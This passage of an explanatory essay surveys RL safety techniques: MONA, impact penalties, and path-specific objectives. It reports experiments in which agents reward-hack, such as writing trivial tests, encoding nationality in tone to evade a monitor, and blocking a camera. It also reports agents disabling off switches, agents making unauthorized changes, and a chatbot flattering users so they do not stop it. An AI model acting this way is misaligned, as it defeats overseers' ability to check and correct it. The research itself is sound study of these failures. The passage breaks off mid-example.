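If the task ends at the time limit, "Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends showing the agent how much time is left. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap, where it earns 1 point for the jump and then loses 1 point per step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which an agent can't do without knowing the remaining time. When Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, was given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This helps maximize distance over 300 steps, but a robot that had to continue would have fallen.

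The correction has since become routine. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that it significantly improved results on several simulated walking robots, but noted that researchers often overlooked the issue or did not document how they had handled it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the distinction between real endings and time limits as standard practice. In some tasks, rewards after a reset should also count. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested common learning methods on such tasks in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*.

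### Cutting off later rewards on purpose

Pardo and colleagues restored later rewards that programmers had left out by mistake, whereas *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) leaves out later rewards deliberately. It aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want, and particularly hacks that need several steps. An overseer may not recognize such a hack even after seeing every step. But if a reward at step 10 has no influence on how training adjusts step 1, training gives the agent no reason to use step 1 to prepare for that reward.

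A short horizon can mean two things, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains: the episode may be short, or the agent may look only a few steps ahead at each point in a long one. Farquhar and colleagues want the second kind. Ordinary training looks for the action a, in state s, that maximizes

r(s, a) + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the next steps. Setting γ to 0 leaves only r(s, a). The agent is then completely myopic, and the walker would quit even two steps from its goal, because the next step costs a point.

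MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", supplies the missing foresight through a second reward. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what it leads to. The agent receives this estimate immediately. Its objective is to maximize

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. In practice, the programmer splits each recorded run into episodes of one step, adds the approval to each step's reward and trains the agent in the usual way.

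Suppose the walker is again 15 steps from its goal, and the overseer's approval is a forecast of all the points still to come after the next step. If the overseer uses the original scoring, the forecast is 10 − 14 = −4, so the step is worth −1 − 4 = −5 and the walker quits as before. If the overseer thinks the goal is worth 20 points, the forecast is 20 − 14 = 6, so the step is worth −1 + 6 = 5 and the walker sets off.

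Ordinary training on these positive scores would teach the agent to wander, since each extra step would add to its total. Under MONA, the agent compares only the scores of the actions available now, not running totals, and a step towards the goal scores higher than a step away from it.

### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. They used the same rewards for each step in both and changed only whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

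In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on the share of these tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, held back 500 others for evaluation and repeated each method ten times. They told Gemini to behave like a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to show much improvement.

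After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had found a shortcut. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. When writing tests, the MONA agent earned no reward for making the code easier to write, so it wrote more varied tests and learned to solve the problems.

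The second setting was a simulated loan office. The model summarized an application, then decided whether to accept it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the balance of income and spending did so 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

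(0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −1) = 0.4

A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary training produced an agent that never triggered the monitor but scored well above 0.4. It had learned to write more gloomily about the finances of English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, than about those of Welsh applicants. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference. The monitor itself had little effect. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone.

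In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, the agent can delay the end of the episode. It moves on a grid of 16 squares, earning 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and losing 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designer expects the agent to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. In the results released with the paper, ordinary training led to this hack in 91.5% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA, with approval based on a perfect forecast of the intended behaviour, led to the hack in 0% of cases and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

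An agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training learned to stop under MONA, so the method can undo the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it. Hacking became more common as the researchers lengthened the horizon. But when they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

### The overseer's forecast becomes the boundary

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true future value of each action under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy for the original reward. If approval instead reflects how an expert would continue, the agent does at least as well as the expert. A one-step objective can therefore support good long-term behaviour, but this depends heavily on the overseer's forecast, because a later consequence affects training only if the overseer expects it and gives it weight.

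Forecasting from real outcomes can bring reward hacking back. In the loan-office experiment, the researchers tried having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the rewarded answer, and nationality influenced the decisions again. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the whole run to finish and uses the final reward as the approval has recreated ordinary training.

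A more capable forecaster can cause the same problem without seeing any outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each summary will do. The traders might notice the hidden hint about nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, so the overseer would approve the hack without knowing it. The forecaster therefore has to judge whether an action is useful for the intended task, which is harder than predicting its score.

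Nobody has shown how to build such an overseer with few resources. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect forecast with two small models, one trained to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best version never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to hack. Heath also trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring back the hacking.

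### Is a shorter horizon safer?

A short horizon alone makes an agent ignore distant harm as well as distant reward. With a one-hour horizon, the insulin program has no incentive to plan a trick for tomorrow or to avoid a dose that causes harm after that hour. MONA can prevent that dose only if the overseer foresees the danger, and the overseer may miss it when giving feedback before the effects appear.

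Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, the objective for each action gives the agent an incentive to influence the action's immediate result and the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards. MONA excludes consequences according to when they occur, while other methods block chosen causal routes. The agent may still exploit the current step, for example by writing code that recognizes the expected tests and prints the right answers, or by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. It might also have acquired long-term aims from another part of its training, and MONA would not necessarily remove them.

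Even the rule that a longer horizon earns more reward has exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths, where an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91. These rewards would produce that result:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

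If the agent looks one step ahead, it compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. If it looks all three steps ahead, it takes the upper path again. A short-sighted agent could likewise start a hack without planning the rest, if the first part happened to be rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than searching for multi-step hacks. That is plausible, but their theorem doesn't establish it.

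The length of a step matters too. If one step is a whole research project, the agent can carry out an elaborate deception inside it, and MONA offers no protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, which may mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

This kind of safety can reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game in which experts first took its 37th move for a blunder. An overseer who scored moves by how promising they looked would probably have discouraged that move. In Go, this would weaken play with no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is flawed, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be a hack, and MONA sacrifices some brilliant moves to avoid hacks.

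Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, which they considered too weak and too easy to correct to justify the method's drawbacks. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, because the loan agent had learned to pass its monitor's checks while still using nationality. They would use MONA sooner where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and developers do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

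## Penalties for side effects

Instead of relying on an overseer's foresight, as MONA does, other researchers have tried charging an agent for every change it makes, whether or not anyone thought to forbid it. The agent maximizes

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where the baseline is the state of the world against which the agent's effects are measured, d is the distance between the two states, and β is a weight that the designer chooses.

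*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains the weight with two household tasks. A robot crossing a room can knock over a vase or walk around it, while a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for either breakage, without the designer having to mention vases or eggs. The detour around the vase loses 1 point and the omelette earns 50. The robot will walk around the vase, because losing 1 point is better than losing 10, but it will break the eggs for a net gain of 40.

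This objective can count effects anywhere in the world, but it counts those outside the task reward only as penalties. This is a problem when the effects are good.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. The agent is then penalized for every later difference, including those that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, a behavior they call interference.

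The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent pays nothing for that. But it does pay for the results of its own success. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If that costs 1 point per step and 19 steps remain, the agent's totals are

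Leave the vase safe: 50 − 19 = 31

Put it back, so that it breaks after 5 steps: 50 − 5 = 45

The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting its reward and then letting the vase break. This is called offsetting: undoing the later effects of a completed task to return the world to the baseline.

The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. It changes at every step, so the agent is penalized only once for lifting the vase off the belt. After that, the vase will stay safe if the agent does nothing, so putting it back would count as a new change and bring another penalty.

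This baseline can miss delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing. Designers can correct this by comparing two simulated futures, one starting from the current state and one from the baseline, with the agent doing nothing further in either. But this can penalize actions that are safe only if the agent follows them up. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that jumps and, in the simulation, cannot prepare to land.

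Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline when it leads to disaster. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car judged against that baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside, because the crash would have spilled it too.

### Curing cancer without changing the death rate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagined asking an AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI finds a cure, then keeps the number of deaths worldwide each year constant by killing about as many people as the cure saves.

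Suppose the AI earns 100 points for the cure and pays a charge for each year in which fewer people die than if it had done nothing. Over twenty years, its totals are:

| Plan | Charge of 10 a year | Charge of 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cure cancer and let the survivors live | −100 | 80 |
| Cure cancer and restore the death rate after one year | 90 | 99 |

Lowering the penalty's weight makes the good plan score higher than doing nothing, but killing people still scores highest. A finer measure of distance might detect that different people had died, but the extra survivors would still count as a deviation.

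The calculation treats a consequence of success as damage, like an analysis that counts the costs of a treatment's survivors but not their years of life. An accountant who makes that mistake will reject the treatment, but the AI can do something worse by collecting the reward for the cure and then getting rid of the survivors. The AI's penalty is also harder to defend than the accountant's figure, because survivors' medical care uses real resources, while the penalty is for the change itself.

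With a stepwise baseline, the AI would have no reason to kill anyone after releasing the cure, because the survivors would be alive by default. But if the designer added simulations to catch delayed effects, the AI would be penalized for the expected survivors when it released the cure. If two cures earned the same 100 points, it would choose the one that saved fewer people.

A designer could instead exempt everything that follows from completing the task. Yudkowsky objects that this allows too much. If the cure could copy itself and went on to consume the biosphere, that would also follow from completing the task. The designer needs to know what people value to separate the welcome consequences from the others, and a general penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

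### Measuring the distance

The amount of matter an agent moves is a poor measure of its impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an argument that slightly disturbing the Earth's motion could, over a billion years, displace so much mass that killing everyone would look trivial by comparison. Most proposals therefore measure how an action changes what the agent can still do.

A small puzzle shows the differences between them. An agent has to reach a goal, but a box blocks the way. With the scores in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route earns 45 points but pushes the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. A detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43. The designer's true score, which the agent cannot see, deducts 10 points for the corner, so the detour is better, 43 to 35.

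Unreachability is a simple measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline state. In this puzzle, the agent can't return exactly after either push. Even if it pushes the box back from the side, it ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the detour can't score higher, whatever weight the penalty has.

Relative reachability counts the possibilities that an action removes:

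d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R is 1 if the agent is already in state s and 0 if it can never get there. R can also decrease as the number of steps needed to reach s increases. Suppose there are 100 possible states, and that pushing the box into the corner puts 40 of them out of reach while pushing it sideways puts 10 out of reach. The penalties are 0.4β and 0.1β, so the agent takes the detour if the difference, 0.3β, is greater than the 2 points it loses by doing so. This requires the weight β to be above about 6.7. But the basic formula penalizes the loss of every state equally, whether or not people care about that state.

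Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of other goals and measures how much the agent's best possible score on each has changed:

d = average over all goals of |V(baseline) − V(current)|

The absolute value penalizes an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, which can discourage it from acquiring power. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues that used the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for any change did not.

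Penalizing any change also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a general impact penalty would discourage it from using that method. If the penalty depended on the mass of waste released, the AI would prefer releasing a small amount of poison to releasing a larger amount of harmless oxygen. A penalty based on attainable utility could reflect such differences if the designer chose suitable goals, but badly chosen goals would bring back the original problem of a faulty reward.

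Measures based on an agent's abilities also have a loophole. Naiff and Goel explain that an agent that must not gain power itself could build a second agent, outside its control, to gain power instead.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, replaced the penalty with a reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. If a task would take n steps from the current state and m steps from the baseline, the agent's credit for it is

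γ^max(n, m)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gets no extra credit for making a task easier than it would have been in the baseline. In tests without this limit, the agent took the sushi from the customer in every episode, because a future task might need the sushi. With the limit, it never did.

Calculating this reward exactly prevented every side effect in the smaller puzzles, but the calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. When a neural network approximated the reward for that puzzle, the agent caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

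### The conveyor-belt experiments

The 2018 experiments tested the three baselines on the sushi and the vase. Each agent learned over 10,000 episodes, and Krakovna and colleagues scored its behaviour from 0, for interference or offsetting, to 1, for what the designer wanted. With relative reachability that took the number of steps into account, the results were:

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
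|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi (interference) | Agent leaves the vase safe |
| Inaction | Agent leaves the sushi | Agent puts the vase back (offsetting) |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the sushi | Agent leaves the vase safe |

Agents without any penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so the penalties caused the scores of 0 in the table. A better weight would not have helped much, because the researchers had tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. But they chose it using the true score, which a designer outside the laboratory would not have. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be very narrow. A designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm.

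Some combinations avoided the problems for reasons that might not hold elsewhere. Combining unreachability with the starting-state baseline did not lead to interference, because the moving belt made the starting state impossible to restore whatever the agent did. The inaction baseline did not lead to offsetting when the penalty covered only irreversible losses. Lifting the vase off the belt was reversible, so it incurred no penalty for the agent to offset.

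### When should an agent undo what it has done?

The stepwise baseline performed well in these experiments, but in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues recommended the ordinary inaction baseline instead, because some offsetting is useful. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping and needs to close it so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase in the house.

With a stepwise baseline and simulations, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards, and the vase will break by default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close the door. With the inaction baseline, the agent never opened the door and the vase is intact, so closing the door moves the world back towards the baseline and avoids the penalty.

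Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, whereas keeping the vase intact is the purpose of lifting it off the belt. Neither baseline distinguishes between the two. Krakovna and colleagues proposed that the task reward should do so, by paying the agent for as long as the task remains done. In the earlier example, suppose the agent earns 3 points for every step in which the vase is off the belt or unbroken, instead of 50 points once, and still pays 1 point per step for the deviation:

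Leave the vase safe: 19 × (3 − 1) = 38

Put it back, so that it breaks after 5 steps: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10

The agent now leaves the vase alone. The same change would protect the cancer survivors if the AI's reward for each year they lived were larger than its penalty for the change in the death rate. The objective would then count the benefits of success over the same period as the penalties.

Lindner and colleagues agree that the two kinds of offsetting need different treatment, but they have three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real damage in the states that earn it. Many tasks have no clear end and give rewards along the way. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished the task has a reason to resist being switched off.

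Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, to identify everything that follows from reaching the goal. The agent would have to leave those consequences alone but could undo its other effects. This requires an accurate graph, and they leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal. Causal graphs can also help designers remove an incentive without penalizing change.

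Naiff and Goel add that timing matters. Closing a door a minute after opening it is usually harmless, but undoing an old change can hurt people who have since made decisions based on it. Letting the agent offset its effects only for a short period would therefore be safer than letting it do so indefinitely. This limit would work better for the open door than for the cancer cure, where even a few days of offsetting could kill people.

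### Side effects in today's agents

Researchers still use these penalties, mostly as parts of larger designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only harmful changes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) places an attainable-utility term above the task in a ranked list of objectives, so that a high task reward cannot outweigh it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility formula to supervising language-model agents and automatically adjusts the penalty's weight as failures occur.

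In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on a text version of the box puzzle, without explaining the goal or the rewards. The models' true scores averaged 6.4 to 9.5 points below the scores they could observe. If the most a model can lose is the 10 points for the corner, the models must have pushed the box somewhere harmful in most episodes, though Çağatan and Zhao do not treat the gap as large. The models were not asked to keep the box retrievable or penalized for failing to, so the result shows that the problem persists but doesn't test the penalties.

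Recent evaluations of office and coding agents often do without a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of changes the user has authorized. Any other change counts as a side effect. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series is a violation.

Eleven models attempted every task. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these violations came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

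A list of permissions avoids both problems from the conveyor belt example. An agent is not responsible for other people's changes, so it has no reason to interfere with them. The changes that complete the task are on the list, so it has no reason to reverse them. The evaluation also checks that the final state meets the goal, so an agent that moved a meeting and then moved it back would fail. But somebody has to write a list for every task, and impact penalties were meant to avoid that work. The list also covers only the agent's own actions, and a violation counts the same whether its consequences are trivial or serious.

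*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the harm instead of the permissions. In one of its coding tasks, an agent must write a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change. A relative-reachability penalty would probably penalize this, because the agent could no longer restore that file to its original state.

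Leading agents completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues had selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so the figures do not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Each test also checks for only one kind of damage, so an agent can pass while causing another.

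## Excluding chosen causal paths from an objective

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when it changes the world, even in ways that people welcome. This is too broad for a designer who only wants to remove a video recommender's incentive to change its users' tastes. The recommender does not need to keep those tastes fixed, and it should not be penalized when they change for other reasons. One way to remove only the incentive is to choose which causal paths from an action to the reward should count, and to calculate the reward as if the action had no effect through the others.

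### Where an incentive can exist

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. It marks what the agent decides and what the agent tries to maximize, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a system that chooses posts to get as many clicks as possible. Its central part has two routes:

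posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

A post can get clicks because it suits the user (the upper path) or because it changes the user so that clicks become easier to get (the lower path), for example by stirring up strong emotions that make the user more predictable.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path, a chain of arrows that all point forward, runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. The user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path. Opinions the user held beforehand also affect clicks, but they are not on such a path because no post can change them. If the posts also reduce the user's sleep, and sleep has no effect on clicks, the system has no incentive to control sleep, though it may still keep the user awake every night as a side effect.

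A designer can apply the rule before measuring anything, because it requires only the causal diagram. An incentive is possible only if there is a path, and the diagram cannot show how strong the incentive is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intentions. It ties intention to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive depends on whether the best policy would gain or lose from control over the variable. In their work on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues apply the path rule to prove that an agent has no incentive to influence later rewards.

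Everitt and colleagues also suggest redesigning the system so that it earns reward for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system would then still be rewarded for choosing suitable posts, but not for changing the user's opinions. If the model were trained on data from people whom earlier posts had already influenced, its predictions would reflect that influence, so they propose training it on the clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

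### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this redesign into a general method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A variable can be hard to reward for five reasons:

- Nobody has an acceptable ranking of its values, or writing one down would be wrong, as with users' political views.
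- A ranking exists, but the designers may not be able to describe it accurately.
- The agent could disable the reward. If it rewrote the program that calculates its score, the new program might not punish it for doing so.
- The law forbids the reward. Paying a trading system to move a market price could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers want to separate roles, much as a judge may have to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

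### Holding a variable at its default value

The path-specific objective counts only the effects that travel along chosen causal routes. Let *a* be an action the agent is considering, *d* a default action that the designer has chosen, and Z the delicate variables. If U is the total reward, the two objectives are

Ordinary: U(a, Z as it would be after a)

Path-specific: U(a, Z as it would be after d)

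The designer forecasts how the delicate variables would develop after the default action and uses that one forecast to score every action. Since no action can alter the forecast, changing the delicate variables cannot improve an action's score.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrate this in a small game. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10 points. If the objective holds the person's position at its present value, the agent calculates that the short path will be blocked even after a push, so it takes the long path.

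They then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. After such a push, the objective treated the person as being in the river, and the agent used the short path. It averaged 1.43 points. On a second scale that deducts 11 points for a push, it averaged 0.9, while the ordinary agent scored −1. The agent responds to what has happened to the person without trying to cause it. It also has no reason to help the person out of the water.

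### A recommender that can change tastes

Take a recommender that chooses one video for a user today and will show the same user ten more tomorrow. The chance of a click today is 60% for a documentary and 50% for a video designed to cause outrage. After the documentary, the user will click on six of tomorrow's ten videos. After the outrage video, the user will want more of the same and click on nine. The expected clicks are

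Documentary: 0.6 + 6 = 6.6

Outrage video: 0.5 + 9 = 9.5

An ordinary recommender chooses outrage. If the designer treats tastes as delicate and makes the documentary the default, both choices receive the six clicks that would follow the documentary:

Documentary: 0.6 + 6 = 6.6

Outrage video: 0.5 + 6 = 6.5

The recommender now chooses the documentary, because only today's clicks distinguish the two.

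Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in a simulation built by other researchers, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommended articles over 2,000 steps in 20 parallel environments, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. Users who clicked became more loyal and returned more often, and users also became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar et al. treated users' tastes, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they considered it acceptable to win loyalty through good service.

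The scores used to pick the best networks were calculated as if users' tastes had followed a default course, which was set in three ways. One froze tastes at their starting point, another simulated how a random recommender would have changed them, and the third assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step. Over 100 repetitions, all three slowed the change in tastes compared with ordinary training, and the random recommender worked slightly better than the others. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed about as much as under ordinary training, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

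An earlier remedy did worse in the end. It kept moving the networks between environments so that none could benefit from the tastes it had shaped. This slowed learning at first, and users' tastes changed less. But it eventually made the recommendations more accurate, so users saw more of what they already liked and their tastes changed more.

### Drug A with some of its effects left out

Health economists do not describe their rules as path-specific objectives, but the invented drug A can serve as an illustration. It costs £30,000 and adds 1.5 QALYs, during which the patient needs £16,000 of unrelated care. If each QALY is worth £35,000, the objective is the value of the QALYs minus the costs, and the drug affects it in these ways:

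drug → price → objective

drug → survival → QALYs → objective

drug → survival → unrelated care → cost → objective

drug → survival → unrelated care → QALYs → objective

The last route is there because unrelated care produces 0.9 of the 1.5 QALYs. The default action is not to treat, in which case the patient dies and needs no care in those two years. The result depends on which routes the analyst blocks:

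| Effects left out | Calculation | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5 × £35,000) − £30,000 − £16,000 | £6,500 |
| The cost of unrelated care | (1.5 × £35,000) − £30,000 | £22,500 |
| Everything that passes through unrelated care | (0.6 × £35,000) − £30,000 | −£9,000 |
| Everything that passes through survival | −£30,000 | −£30,000 |

Leaving out the cost of unrelated care while still counting its QALYs reproduces NICE's exclusion. The formula for delicate variables would give a different result because it holds a variable at its default value everywhere. Holding unrelated care at zero removes both the £16,000 cost and the 0.9 QALYs.

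Treating survival as delicate removes the drug's whole benefit, so drug A is not worth buying at any price above zero. A recommender can do its job without credit for changing tastes, but this drug's only purpose is survival. The method excludes whatever the designer treats as delicate, even when that choice is absurd.

Statisticians have developed a similar method for real treatments. In *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026) choose the treatment that gives each patient the best expected outcome minus cost, while holding one intermediate variable at the value it would have under a reference treatment. In an earlier study they cite, researchers chose HIV drugs for their effect on patients' immune cells while holding fixed, in the same way, how reliably patients took the drugs. Dolmatov and colleagues use the fixed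 value in both the outcome and the cost, so excluding a causal path does not by itself make the count of outcomes and costs one-sided.

### The effect can outlast the incentive

If the outrage video had a 70% chance of a click today, the path-specific recommender would show it, because 0.7 + 6 is more than 0.6 + 6. The user's tastes would then change as they would under an ordinary recommender, because the objective doesn't penalize changing them; it only stops rewarding it.

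Even a random recommender changed users' tastes in the simulation, because users grew more interested in anything they saw. Accurate recommenders changed tastes faster by repeating the same topics.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore also require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that actions with some other aim are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but delicate variable to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots, yet survives being used as a mallet. Software can also be both stable and delicate. If a program makes users type a project's name before deleting it, few will delete a project by accident, but an attacker can easily type the name.

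Political views may be fairly stable, since most people already face pressure from many directions. It seems hard to prove that a variable is stable, though a single example of ordinary behaviour doing harm would show that it isn't. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone will still do so if the content a user finds most interesting is also radicalizing.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the effect itself by capping how far a system may move a person's preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them, both in a single step and in total. The cap would apply to the outrage video regardless of why the recommender showed it. But it requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, which raises a difficulty that impact penalties also face.

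### Choosing the default

In the two-video example, the default does not affect the choice because it adds the same number of clicks to both options. It can affect the choice if the recommender must also order tomorrow's videos today. With present tastes, the user would click on six of ten documentaries or five of ten outrage videos. After watching an outrage video today, the user would click on four of ten documentaries or nine of ten outrage videos.

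If the documentary is the default, the recommender shows it, orders ten more documentaries and gets six clicks tomorrow. If the outrage video is the default, the recommender still shows the documentary today, because it is more likely to get a click. But it then orders ten outrage videos, because its objective is calculated as if the user's tastes had already changed, and the real user clicks on only five of them.

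Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard the behaviour of a trustworthy policy as the most principled default, provided the designer can simulate its effects. A rule for how the variable usually develops is a rougher substitute, and freezing the variable at its current value works if it would change little anyway. In each case, the forecast must not depend on the action under consideration, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the variable.

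### What experiments cannot measure

The designer also has to combine the default forecast with the action's real effects, which becomes difficult when a task lasts several steps. For example, today's video affects how loyal the user becomes. Loyalty leads to more clicks, which the designer wants to count, but it also exposes the user to more videos, which change the user's tastes, an effect the designer wants to exclude.

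To calculate the objective, the designer needs to know how many clicks the user would make if they had the loyalty produced by the chosen video but the tastes they would have developed with the loyalty produced by the default video. No experiment can observe both that loyalty and those tastes in the same user, because the user can see only one of the two videos first. Experiments can measure such effects over a single step, but generally not over several. A simulator can measure them over several steps because it can replay the same user and the same chance events with a different video.

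Medical researchers face this problem when a treatment affects something that influences both the variable they want to hold fixed and the final outcome. Dolmatov and colleagues replace the value a patient would have had under the reference treatment with one drawn at random from the values of similar patients. This makes many effects measurable, but holding one of several intermediate variables fixed still requires a strong assumption. They consider the method best suited to cases where that variable has little connection with the others. A user's tastes and loyalty are probably too closely connected for the method to suit them.

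The designer must also have a correct diagram and be able to observe the delicate variables, which is difficult when they are people's beliefs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

### Indifference to being switched off

The same method can remove an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) discuss a chatbot whose reward depends on how long people talk to it. It can influence whether a user asks it to stop. Say that a conversation earns 10 points if it continues and none if the user ends it, and that users end half of them. Flattery costs the chatbot 1 point but reduces the share of users who stop to a tenth:

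No flattery: 0.5 × 10 = 5

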